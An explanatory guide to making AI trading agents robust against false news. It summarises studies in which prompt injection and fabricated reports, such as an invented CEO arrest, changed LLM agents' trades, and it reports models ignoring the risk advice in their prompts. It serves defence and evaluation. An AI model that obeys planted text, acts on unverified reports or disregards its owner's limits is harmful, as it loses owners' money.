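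The outcome measure was an index of the firms' profits, which is 0 at the normal competitive level, 1 when the firms together earn as much as a monopoly would, and negative when profits fall below the competitive level. Added commentary had larger effects than changes of format or order. The sentence about weakening demand lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88 for GPT-4o, and from 0.72 to −0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A sentence about aggressive competitors lowered it to −1.90 for GPT-4o and, in a single run, to −0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neutral sentences in the same position, tested on three smaller models, had no statistically significant effect individually.

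Formatting alone had a less consistent effect. Writing the prices out in words made little difference to GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's index from 0.59 to −0.24, but there were only five runs and their results varied widely. Format changes raised the index of Llama-8B, a small open model, by an average of 1.28, but its index without any changes differed by more than that between the main experiment (−1.19) and a later set of runs (0.79). Some of the format changes also altered the information itself, for example by rounding prices to one decimal place. The evidence that formatting matters is therefore much weaker than the evidence about commentary.

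Lee and Park tried two defences. Removing the commentary before the model read it brought the index back to 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Limiting the prices the model could set worked less well, leaving GPT-4o at −1.60. Claude Haiku 4.5 was at −1.09, worse than with no defence.

Outside the simulation, removing all commentary may also remove real news, such as a sentence about weakening demand. The owner of the $20,000 account can avoid this problem for the token, because code that compares the price with $1.60 doesn't read commentary. An agent that watches for an arrest has to read the article, but it doesn't need a columnist's opinion of the share price.

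### Instructions hidden in the news

Prompt injection goes further than misleading commentary because the planted text contains new instructions for the model. An attacker can put this text in a social media post or a comment under an article, and the model cannot reliably separate it from the instructions it is supposed to follow.

Wang and Saxena tested prompt injection and invented news on a GPT-4o-mini agent that traded 15 US stocks. Prompt injection changed the agent's decision in 14% of trials on average, compared with 62% for invented news. They attribute the lower rate to the agent's clear trading policy, which it has little reason to abandon when a post tells it to. The 14% includes any change in the action or the number of shares, even changes that would not have helped the attacker. The tested agent could only buy, sell or hold. An agent that can also send messages or transfer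 tokens gives an attacker more actions to try to trigger.

A success rate of 14% is still too high for text that anybody can post many times. If each attempt independently had a 14% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 53%. The real figure could be lower, since a text that fails once against a model will often fail again, but an attacker can also vary the wording.

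A safer design separates reading from trading. A model reads the article and can only fill in a form, and ordinary code checks whether the form justifies a sale. An injected instruction can still falsify the form, but it can't make the model place an order, because the model has no connection to the account.

### From text to a decision

The arrest instruction could use that design as follows:

1. Ordinary code extracts the text that a human reader would see, converts unusual characters to their standard forms, and saves the original page for the record. If a company's name mixes two alphabets, the code sets the item aside.
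2. The reading model fills in four fields. "Who" gives the company's ticker symbol, the person's name and their current job. "What" gives the event and its status: it has happened, somebody has denied it, or it may happen later. "When" gives the time of first publication, and "according to whom" names the original source, such as the police or a former employee.
3. For each field, the model copies the words that support it. The code checks that these words really occur in the article or its publication record.
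4. The code compares the fields with the owner's instruction. The ticker must match, the status must be "has happened", the first publication must be recent, and the source must be one that the owner accepts. Any number needs a unit and a plausible size.
5. If a field is missing or fails its check, the agent does not trade. It sends the item to the owner with the reason.

The United story shows why the third field has to be strict. The article had no date, so an agent reading it should leave the field empty. If the agent accepted the date in Google's search results, as the reporter did, the story would pass. The code should therefore never use the date a search engine or the agent found the page.

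Copying the supporting words protects against details the model has invented, but not against passages it has misunderstood. For example, the article about Friday's hearing contains the words "faces arrest", and a model could copy them but still mark the arrest as having happened. The code can catch some of these errors by looking for words such as "if", "denies" and "former" near the copied passage and sending those items to the owner. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure, and a fabricated report with a plausible name, time and source could pass it.

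When a report has a missing field, waiting for the owner to check it can be better than selling immediately. Suppose half of these reports are true, and that selling the 100 shares gains $400 on a true report and loses $1,000 on a false one, compared with waiting. Selling every time would then lose an average of $300 per report.

The agent may not need the owner to resolve a missing detail. If police have arrested the chief executive of a large company, other outlets will soon publish reports with the missing details, and the agent can act on one of those. If the company is small and only one local newspaper covers it, no better report may follow, so the agent usually has to wait for the owner when a field is missing.

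## Checking that a report is true before acting on it

A report can name the right company, carry today's date and state plainly that police have made an arrest, and still be false. An agent can check it by provenance (verifiable evidence of who issued it and when) or by corroboration (confirmation by a source that did not copy it).

### Two false reports that moved the market

On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US shares, lost an estimated $136 billion in value. Wang and Saxena, who recount the attack, know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved.

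The false headline of 7 April 2025 began with a television interview. Share prices had been falling for days because President Trump had announced new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide what he was going to decide. Less than two hours later, an anonymous account on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

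The table combines timelines from Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025), CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

| Time | Who repeated or denied the claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
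| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers | A headline that it said trading desks had been passing around since 10:09 |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg | Another X post, and the rise in share prices |
| 10:15 | A presenter on the business channel CNBC | A headline whose source CNBC was still looking for |
| By 10:18 | CNBC's on-screen banner | An employee's mistaken belief that someone had confirmed the claim |
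| 10:19 or 10:20 | Reuters | CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC, reporting that the claim was false | The White House press secretary |

The S&P 500 companies gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional. The Journal, an Irish news site, reports a rise of nearly 6% from just before the headline. Fortune (2025) reports more than 7%, probably because it measures from the morning's low, and prices had already begun to recover before the headline appeared.

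An agent that waited for two established news organisations to carry the story would have seen it from both CNBC and Reuters by 10:20, and would have bought just after the peak. Both had taken the claim from the same anonymous posts. Reuters named CNBC as its source, so the agent could have learned from the alert that the two reports were not independent.

The person behind the Walter Bloomberg account couldn't find the headline on the main news services, but decided it was reliable because the market had risen 4.5%. This reasoning was probably circular, since other traders may well have pushed prices up after seeing the same headline. An agent that treats a jump in the share price as confirmation of the news makes the same mistake.

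Hassett's interview had been public since 8:30, and at 10:14 the market news site ForexLive warned that the headline's source was unclear. Comparing the headline with the interview would have exposed the error sooner than waiting for the White House denial, which came 22 minutes after the first X post. The denial also did not reliably indicate future policy, since two days later Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for every country except China.

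Nobody seems to have measured how much of the buying was automated. Newser's *How an Errant Headline Caused Markets to Surge* cites NBC's view that trading software "likely picked up on the false claim", and Wealth Professional blames high-frequency trading without estimating its share of the buying. The speed of the rise suggests that programs were involved. But people reacted quickly too. CNN's reporter on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange heard cheering at about 10:12.

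### What a second source is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a second source adds. It works with odds, which are the chance that the report is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (share of true reports the source confirms ÷ share of false reports it confirms)

The improved detector from the base-rate example produces 0.95 true firings for every 1.25 false ones, so the odds that a firing is true are 0.76, or a 43% chance. Suppose the agent waits for a second source that confirms 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. A true report is then 18 times as likely to be confirmed as a false one, so a confirmation raises the odds to 13.7 and the chance that the report is true to 93%. That is well above the 71% required for an unattended sale of the 100 shares.

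A source that always copies the first report confirms every report, true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that the report is true stays at 43%, however famous the source is. Many outlets copy some reports and check others themselves. If the second source copies half the time, its confirmation raises the chance only to 58%. The chance reaches 71% only if the source copies less than about a quarter of the time.

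The last column of the table compares an unattended sale with leaving the decision to an owner who checks every report perfectly. As before, selling at once gains $400 on a true report and loses $1,000 on a false one. The figures leave out the cost of waiting for the second source, and the rates for a company filing are invented for illustration.

| Second source | Confirms true reports | Confirms false reports | Chance the report is true, once confirmed | Average result per firing |
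|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 43% | −$395 |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 43% | −$395 |
| Copies half the time | 95% | 52.5% | 58% | −$134 |
| Independent | 90% | 5% | 93% | +$127 |
| Filing signed by the company | 50% | 0.1% | 99.7% | +$86 |

The company filing gives near certainty but earns less on average than the independent source, because it misses half of the true reports. The most reliable confirmation therefore doesn't always give the highest average return, though an owner who can't afford a $1,000 mistake might still prefer the filing.

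If the report is true, the price keeps falling while the agent waits for confirmation, so less of the $400 remains. With the independent source, selling after the wait is still better than leaving the sale to the owner as long as at least $73 remains, so the agent can wait through most of the price move.

The 5% figure is plausible for honest mistakes, since two reporters seldom make the same mistake independently. It may be far too low for a deliberate hoax, because someone who can plant one report can often plant a second. The owner should therefore choose a second source where the same person would find it hard to plant a report.

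### How readily an agent trades on invented news

An agent without such a check depends on its model to reject false reports, and Wang and Saxena's experiment measured how well a model does this. Their GPT-4o-mini agent reads one stock's prices, standard indicators of recent price movements and the day's news. The attacker can only post in public and doesn't know the agent's instructions.

The researchers first recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news for each of the 15 stocks, then added an invented item to see whether the decision changed. In 150 control runs without an invented item, the agent's decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results. The study covers about 10,000 decisions.

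The 14% success rate for planted instructions includes some that told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Without those, it is 16%, still far below the 62% for invented news. The invented items differed in how well they worked:

| Type of invented item | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific piece of breaking news | 79% |
| A panel of false price indicators | 65% |
| A claim that several sources agree | 62% |
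| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 51% |

Two items changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. One reported that the company's finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, and the other that the chief executive had been arrested. The chief executive's arrest is the trigger in the $20,000 account, and that agent would also have an explicit instruction to sell on it.

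The same kind of item still succeeded in every trial on the three stocks tested, even with up to 240 other headlines in the feed. But those headlines were general market news, and none contradicted the false claim. Wang and Saxena leave a harder test for future work, in which genuine reports about the same company contradict the claim.

The agent was fairly good at matching news to the right company. An item that named a different company changed its decision in only 7% of trials, mostly where the two companies were in related businesses. However, the agent had no way to find out whether the news was true.

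In a second set of tests, which used particular kinds of event, items about regulation and legal trouble changed 67% of decisions on average, while items about market sentiment changed 26%. Good news was more effective than bad news in every matched pair. For example, an invented report of strong earnings changed the decision in 71% of trials, and one of weak earnings in 22%. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the agent usually owning no shares, so good news could prompt it to buy, while bad news often gave it no reason to change its plan. When an item did change the decision, the agent moved in the intended direction 87% of the time.

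#### The agent's position

The results also depended on what the agent was about to do. False price indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy, because the real indicators already supported buying. Specific breaking news changed 69% of hold decisions and all buy decisions. Averaged across all types of item, the share of decisions changed ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider gap than between the most and least effective types of item.

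When the agent already owned the shares, none of the items tested changed its decision. But the agent already planned to sell, and the researchers counted only changes, so this result isn't evidence that it resisted the items. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an agent like the one in the $20,000 account, which owns 100 shares and will keep them unless something happens.

A cautious setting made the agent harder to mislead on some stocks. Across five stocks, the agent changed its decision in 28% of trials when set to cautious and 70% when set to aggressive. The cautious setting improved on the medium one only for the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, where it was never misled. On the two it had planned to buy, the agent was as easy to mislead as on the medium setting.

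#### Larger and newer models

A stronger model gave only partial protection. On five of the most effective items, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of trials, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o ignored the false price indicators and false claims of agreement, which it could compare with real data in its prompt. But it acted on specific breaking news in 93% of trials, because nothing in the prompt contradicted the claim.

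GPT-5, a model designed to reason at length before answering, changed its decision in 45% of trials. The rate was slightly lower, at 43%, for specific breaking news. It never acted on such news for two of the stocks, but for the other three the rate ranged from 33% to 100%.

In most of these tests, the planted item appeared in a separate block that was marked as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a label, and a careful model can respond to it. The researchers therefore also placed the item among ordinary headlines without a label and tested four models from three companies:

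| Model | Decisions changed, item labelled | Decisions changed, item among ordinary headlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled items. But the unlabelled rates are probably higher than an average false report would achieve, because the researchers used the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini and tried them on only three stocks. They tested GPT-5 only on labelled items, so its 45% rate might have been higher without the label.

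#### How much money the agent lost

Changed decisions did not always lose money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading on six stocks, using an account with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowing. A single planted news item raised the account's value by an average of $30 when the news was good and $125 when it was bad. Repeating false good news throughout the period raised it by an average of $1,309, mostly because one stock happened to rise. Repeating false bad news cost the account an average of $309.

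These figures probably understate the danger of a real hoax, because the simulator replayed historical prices, which did not react to the invented news. In April 2025, a buyer who acted on the headline paid a price that the headline had inflated, then lost money when the price fell back. The $1,000 loss in the 100-share example comes from the same kind of reversal, which the simulator cannot produce.

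### Whether a model considers the source

Wang and Saxena also tested which parts of a false report make it convincing. When they removed either the named source or the urgent wording from a report of a chief executive's arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility instead of evidence.

That conclusion needs more support. The drop to zero comes from one item on one stock, with five runs for each wording. The model's settings allowed very little randomness, so five runs of the same text provide little more evidence than one. One of the edits also removed a mention of a trading halt, which is news in itself and not just a sign of credibility.

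Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, reached a different result with a much larger test. They studied programs that search the news and estimate the probability of an event, such as a company becoming insolvent by the end of the year. Their test used 500 questions with known answers and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. For each question, an attacker used a language model to write articles and added them to the collection, but could not change the program or see its searches.

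One false article moved 56% of forecasts across the 50% line, counting only those that started on the other side. Five articles moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. In one case, the program initially gave a 15% chance that Tether, the company behind a widely used crypto token, would become insolvent in 2025. After five false articles, it raised that to 95%.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. When Lu and Zhang ran the same program twice without an attack, 12% of forecasts crossed the line by chance. Five articles that favoured neither answer pushed 30% of forecasts upwards across it. The false content of the five articles therefore accounts for about 44 percentage points of the 74%. The 56% for a single article also overstates the effect of its content, but Lu and Zhang didn't run the comparison that would show by how much.

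The researchers then gave identical articles different publisher labels, which made no practical difference to the forecasts. The average forecast rose by 21.5 percentage points when the label was a major news agency, 21.2 when it was an obscure website, and 21.4 when it was one of the outlets that appeared most often in the collection.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they changed different information about sources. Wang and Saxena deleted a source named in the text of the claim. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name but left the articles' quotations from named officials and analysts in place. A model could ignore the publisher and still be influenced by a quoted official. The publisher's name may also have had little chance to affect the forecast, because a model first condensed each article into a few points.

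Wang and Saxena suggest another explanation, that a trading agent gives weight to the named source while a forecasting program does not. This is possible, but the studies also differed in their models and text lengths. Removing the quoted officials from Lu and Zhang's articles would test the explanation better. For now, Lu and Zhang's finding about publisher labels is much more secure than Wang and Saxena's about named sources.

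However, Lu and Zhang's forecasting programs were weak. They used small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and even the best version was less accurate than answering 15%, the share of events that happened, to every question. Larger models may be more sceptical. Both studies imply that an agent's owner has to check the source in ordinary code, outside the model, because a false report can easily include both a respected publisher's name and an invented official.

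Asking the model to be sceptical was not enough either. One version of Lu and Zhang's program had instructions to distrust single-source reports and to start from how often such events happen. It also kept only the five articles that seemed most relevant. False articles moved 77% of its forecasts, slightly more than the 74% without these changes. The false articles addressed the exact question, so the stricter relevance test discarded more of the genuine ones. On average, 3.7 of the five false articles were among the five it kept.

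### Using several models

Some trading programs divide the work among several models so that one may detect another's mistake. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements against a single agent on eight stocks. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchange views for two rounds before the trader decides. With an aggregator, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, price movements and news sentiment, and another model combines their assessments for the trader.

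| Arrangement | Decisions changed by all types of invented item | Decisions changed by specific breaking news |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 100% |
| Debate | 74% | 100% |
| Chain | 28% | 12% |
| Aggregator | 9% | 12% |

The debate failed because the analysts all came to accept the same false item, and the trader took their agreement as evidence. With an aggregator, the false item still appeared in the analysts' reports, but the trader received it as one doubtful point among several and usually didn't act.

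The aggregator's 9% is less impressive for an agent that is supposed to act on an arrest. A genuine report of an arrest can look exactly like a false one, so a group of models that ignores 88% of false arrest reports may ignore about the same share of genuine ones. Then the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the chance that the report is true is still 43% when the agent acts. Wang and Saxena found that the aggregator made the same decision as the single agent on ordinary news for all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade, and they don't report a test on genuine breaking news.

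The three analysts also read the same feed, so their agreement is not independent evidence that an arrest took place. It can show that a report is inconsistent with the company's finances or share price.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use false news to change the trading decisions of groups of models. The test covered four large technology-related stocks and bitcoin during the first three months of 2026. When a tenth of the news articles were false, the attacker got the decision it wanted on about 20% of the days when the models would otherwise have decided differently. For attacks meant to cause a purchase, raising the false share to 80% increased the success rate only from 19% to 31%, so a small share of false articles was enough to do most of the damage.

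Na and colleagues also had three analysts vote, with only one of them reading the false news. With GPT-4.1 models, false reasons to sell succeeded on only 0.7% of days, but false reasons to buy succeeded on 44%. At least one honest analyst already wanted to buy on about 45% of the days in question, so the misled analyst's vote was enough to make a majority. Misleading two of the three raised the rate to 69%. A vote therefore protects the agent only when the honest analysts would outvote the misled ones, and an owner can't assume that the honest analysts will agree.

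Lu and Zhang found a similar limit when their program made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. One false article moved 18% of forecasts, close to the rate without an attack, but five moved 52%. The median also made the program more accurate on genuine news, so it is worth using even if nobody attacks. But it doesn't help when most of the articles are false, or when one false report has many copies.

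The rates in these studies can't be compared directly, because each study defines success differently and mixes false and genuine news differently. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate than Wang and Saxena. Its attack made small changes to real news about bitcoin, such as altering a number or a cause, and used the agent's reactions to improve later attempts. It changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.7%). The attack could also alter the agent's instructions, which someone who only posts news cannot do. Without that ability, it changed 14 decisions.

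Giving the agent a summary of recent prices and of similar past periods reduced the number from 16 decisions to 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Price history is also more useful for checking a claim about a market trend than for checking a claim about an arrest, which may have no connection to earlier prices.

Like Wang and Saxena, Liu and colleagues found that false news had little effect on returns. Their account gained 23.5% without false news and 22.3% with it, and three less effective attacks increased the gain. Na and colleagues found that their false news raised the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of only $4 per attempt. All three studies used historical prices, so none included the price reversal that follows a real hoax.

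### Choosing a check

Filters that examine only the text can remove clumsy fakes, but they can't separate a well-written false report of an arrest from a true one because, as Wang and Saxena point out, a report's truth doesn't depend on its wording. A filter that blocks such a report for naming a source and sounding urgent will also block genuine breaking news. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend judging every defence by how many attacks still succeed at a stated false-positive rate, which here is the share of genuine news that the defence wrongly blocks.

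Lu and Zhang tested a filter that looks for the unusually predictable wording of machine-written text. It removed all the false articles and 5% of the genuine ones. After a simple change in how the false articles were written, enough got past the filter to move 67% of forecasts. Such a filter also isn't designed to catch errors like the tariff headline, which seems to have begun when a person misread an interview.

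**An allow-list** limits the agent to publishers the owner trusts. When Lu and Zhang accepted only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection, false articles from unknown websites had no measurable effect, and accuracy on genuine news did not fall. But the program read the publisher's name from a label that the attacker could write. When the same false articles carried the names of accepted publishers, 77% of forecasts crossed the threshold.

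An allow-list works only if the agent verifies where an article comes from, for example by retrieving it from the publisher's website or a signed feed. Even then, it would have accepted the 2013 report from AP's hijacked account and the 2025 Reuters alert, because the account was AP's real one and Reuters did issue the alert. The owner should use an allow-list to exclude most false reports with little effort, and still require corroboration for any report that passes.

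**A filing signed by the company** is stronger evidence of a report's source. US companies publish official documents through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, and an agent can check that a filing with a given number exists there. Someone who can only post on social media cannot create such a filing. This check suits events that a company announces itself, such as its results or a takeover. The signature proves only who made the statement, so the company could still be mistaken or lying.

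A signed filing is less useful for confirming an arrest, because the police, a court or a reporter may release the news well before the company says anything. A genuine early report would therefore have no signature from the company. If the agent waits for the filing, much of the $400 gain may be gone. For a small company that few reporters cover, though, the filing may be the first reliable confirmation.

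Independent corroboration is the best check for the arrest instruction, although none of these studies tested it with separate feeds. Wang and Saxena's earlier review of 15 academic trading systems found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets. A single post that says several sources agree is still only one source. Wang and Saxena found that false posts of this kind changed 62% of decisions.

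The agent should count the people or organisations who could know about the arrest first-hand, not the outlets that report it. Ten articles that quote the same former employee count as one origin, while a statement on the police force's own website and a court record count as two. If an article doesn't say how its publisher knows, the agent should assume that it copied an earlier report. This will sometimes delay a sale on true news, but it is worth it because, as the table shows, the sale loses money on average if a source copies even half the time.

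Checking a second channel from the same organisation can also help detect a hijacked account. The hackers who took over AP's Twitter account would have needed access to another system to put the same story on AP's news service. This check doesn't protect against an honest mistake by the organisation, because the same wrong story would appear on both channels.

The owner also has to decide how long the agent should wait. If a report has only one origin, the agent can wait, say, 20 minutes for a second and then pass the decision to the owner. During that time, it should search for both confirmations and denials. For the tariff headline, a 20-minute wait from the first post would have ended two minutes before the White House's denial reached CNBC. The agent would still have avoided the loss, because it would have passed the decision to the owner instead of acting on the unconfirmed report.

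## Limiting what one trigger can do, and stopping the agent

Corroboration reduces the number of false reports an agent acts on, but some still get through. In the Bayes' rule example, about one in 15 reports confirmed by an independent second source is false. The owner therefore has to limit the damage from a single mistake and needs a way to stop the agent that works even when the model is wrong.

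### Why limits belong outside the model

An owner could write "never sell more than 10% of the account at once" into the agent's instructions, but the model has to interpret that limit while reading the false report. If the report says trading may halt within minutes, the model can treat the limit as meant only for ordinary days. Code that compares the size of an order with $2,000 doesn't read the report, so the report can't change the result.

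In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six language models traded on the prediction market Kalshi with $10,000 each. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models frequently ignored the advice about risk in their prompts. The only limits that held were in code: a 15% cap on the money in any one market, and a check that the account could pay for the trade. After 34 days, all six models had lost money, with an average loss of 13.8%. The losses don't show how much harm came from ignoring the advice, because the models also made poor forecasts. The worst model won only 15.4% of its settled bets.

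A second model that reviews each order is a poor substitute for code. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues that such a filter is itself unpredictable, and proposes a gateway that rejects an order unless a program can prove the order is within the limits. For a cap on size, comparing two numbers is enough. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes prototypes in which an LLM translates written policies into rules that a program can enforce, and warns that this brings the unpredictability back. An owner can reduce it by having the model draft the rule once, testing the rule, and then locking the code so that the agent can't edit it.

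The agent must also be unable to bypass the code. Only the program that checks each request should hold the account password, so that the model can't send orders directly to the broker. Published designs offer little help with this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined seven code releases and found no loss or position limit outside the model in any of them.

### A cap on each trade

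The most useful limit is a cap on how much the agent may trade in response to one event. Suppose the owner of a $20,000 account tells the agent to reduce risk on very bad news, and a false headline leads it to sell all $16,000 of the account's shares and tokens. If prices have risen 5% by the time the owner discovers the error, buying everything back costs $16,800, a loss of $800. With a cap of 10% of the account, the agent sells only $2,000 and the loss is $100.

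The cap costs money when the news is true. If prices fall by 5% after the headline, selling everything avoids a loss of $800, while the capped sale avoids only $100. For the arrest instruction, a $2,000 cap lets the agent sell 22 of the 100 shares at $90. Compared with waiting for the owner's check, selling 22 shares gains $88 if the report is true and loses $220 if it is false. Selling all 100 would gain $400 or lose $1,000.

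The chance that the report is true still has to exceed 71% for a sale to be worthwhile, because the cap reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. An owner who knew the exact chance and could afford the loss would do better without a cap, selling all the shares when the chance is above 71% and none when it is below. The cap is useful because it reduces the loss when the owner's estimate is wrong. If the second source is independent, selling all 100 shares after a confirmation earns $305 on average, and selling 22 earns $67. If the source copies half the time, selling all of them loses $189 on average, and selling 22 loses $42. The cap therefore costs $238 when the owner is right about the source and saves only $147 when the owner is wrong. It saves more in worse cases, such as $780 when a hoaxer plants both reports.

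The agent should also trade less when the evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues built an agent for prediction markets that sets the size of its bets with the Kelly criterion. This formula gives the bet size that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run, provided that the gambler knows the odds. Because the agent's probabilities are only estimates, it bets a quarter of that amount:

amount at risk = ¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W

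Here p is the chance of winning, q is the chance at which the bet breaks even, and W is the value of the account. For the sale of shares, q is 71.4%, and each share sold on a false report loses $10. If the chance that the report is true is 72%, the formula allows a risk of $100, so the agent can sell up to ten shares. At 75%, the agent can sell up to 62, and below 71.4% it can't sell any. At 93%, the formula would allow all 100, so the agent still needs the fixed cap of 22 shares in case the 93% estimate is wrong.

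The estimate of p should come from evidence that code can check, such as the number of separate origins, not from the model's confidence. When Wang and colleagues replayed 58 bets based on their agent's past forecasts, a flat stake of $10 per bet lost 10.7%. Staking more when the model's forecast differed most from the market's lost 55.5%, because some of those forecasts were wrong. Fixed checks, which rejected bets for reasons such as old data or too much money on one event, left 42 bets and reduced the loss to 4.7%. Adding the Kelly formula produced a gain of 15.9%, but this was only $131, so a few lucky bets could explain it.

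### Settings for the $20,000 account

The owner could start with these limits on trades that the agent makes because of news:

| Limit | Setting | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sales on one event | $2,000 | Most of the gain from selling early on true news |
| Sales in one day | $4,000 | A sale on a third true event |
| Lowest price | 2% below the best current bid | The whole sale, if the price is falling fast |
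| Loss caused by the agent in one day | $400 | Later sales on true news that day |
| Wait after a sale | 24 hours for that company | A sale on a second true event at the company |
| Borrowing and short selling | Off | Profits from falling prices |
| Withdrawals and transfers | Off | The owner's time, to move money by hand |

With the best bid at $90, the lowest acceptable price is $88.20. If the price is already $86 when the order arrives, the order should expire immediately. If it stayed open, it could sell the shares at $88.20 an hour later, when the price is recovering because the report was false. Wang and colleagues' agent avoids this with "fill or kill" orders, which the market either completes immediately or cancels.

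For the daily loss limit, the code should compare the account with an imaginary copy in which the agent made no trades. If the agent sells 22 shares at $90 and the price returns to $100, this comparison shows a $220 loss. A simple $400 limit on the fall in the account's value would block the sale, because the account has already lost $1,000 when a report of an arrest takes the shares from $100 to $90. It would also miss the loss from a sale triggered by a false report, because the owner then holds cash, which doesn't change in value when the shares recover.

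A separate account limits how much the agent can lose in total. At Robinhood, for example, the agent's account holds only what the customer deposits there. This works well for an agent that buys, since the owner can deposit $500 and risk no more than that. It is less useful for an agent that sells, because the shares the agent is meant to protect have to be in its account.

Permission to trade should not include permission to withdraw. Robinhood's early list of tools contains none for moving money out of the account, though the company says the list isn't complete. A report by the security firm SlowMist and Bitget, which sells its own trading agent, recommends keeping analysis, trading and access to funds in separate modules, according to Crypto Valley Journal. An agent that can't withdraw can still lose money by trading at a manipulated price, so the owner should also restrict it to a short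 list of shares and tokens.

The cap per event fails if the agent treats each headline as a new event. Eight reports of the same arrest would lead to $16,000 of sales at $2,000 each, and the loss on a false story would again be $800. The code should therefore save a label for each event it has acted on, such as "Harlow Foods, chief executive, arrest", and refuse another sale under that label until the owner clears it. The 24-hour wait is a backup for reports that describe the same event so differently that the code gives them different labels. The wait should also apply to buying the shares back, so that contradictory headlines can't make the agent sell and buy repeatedly.

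Owners who connect their own agents may have to build most of these limits themselves. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes the safeguards on several retail platforms. For Robinhood, it lists the separate account, a notification for each trade and the option to disconnect. Public's customers approve each agent before it starts, and customers of SoFi, another US financial firm, set the trading rules in advance. The article mentions no cap on trade size at any of the three.

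### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a program kept trading after it had completed customers' orders, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router, reusing a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

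When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg on new customer orders. Without the counter, it kept trading after the orders were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would have made little difference. A limit on the total position would have worked. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a limit of $2 million, and at the average rate that morning, Knight would have passed it in about one second. But no code connected this limit to the router. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Its other position limits ignored orders that were still open.

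From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so it kept trading after the open while employees searched for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because Power Peg started running on those servers too.

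Knight's router used no language model, and its trigger was correct, since customers had placed the 212 orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The error resembles that of an agent that sells again each time it sees another copy of the same headline. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have stopped the trading almost immediately.

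### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger its entire holding of a crypto token instead of about $300 worth. Its builder, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, explains the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When people on X begged for money, the agent sometimes bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to them. Then its session crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already owned about 52 million of them.

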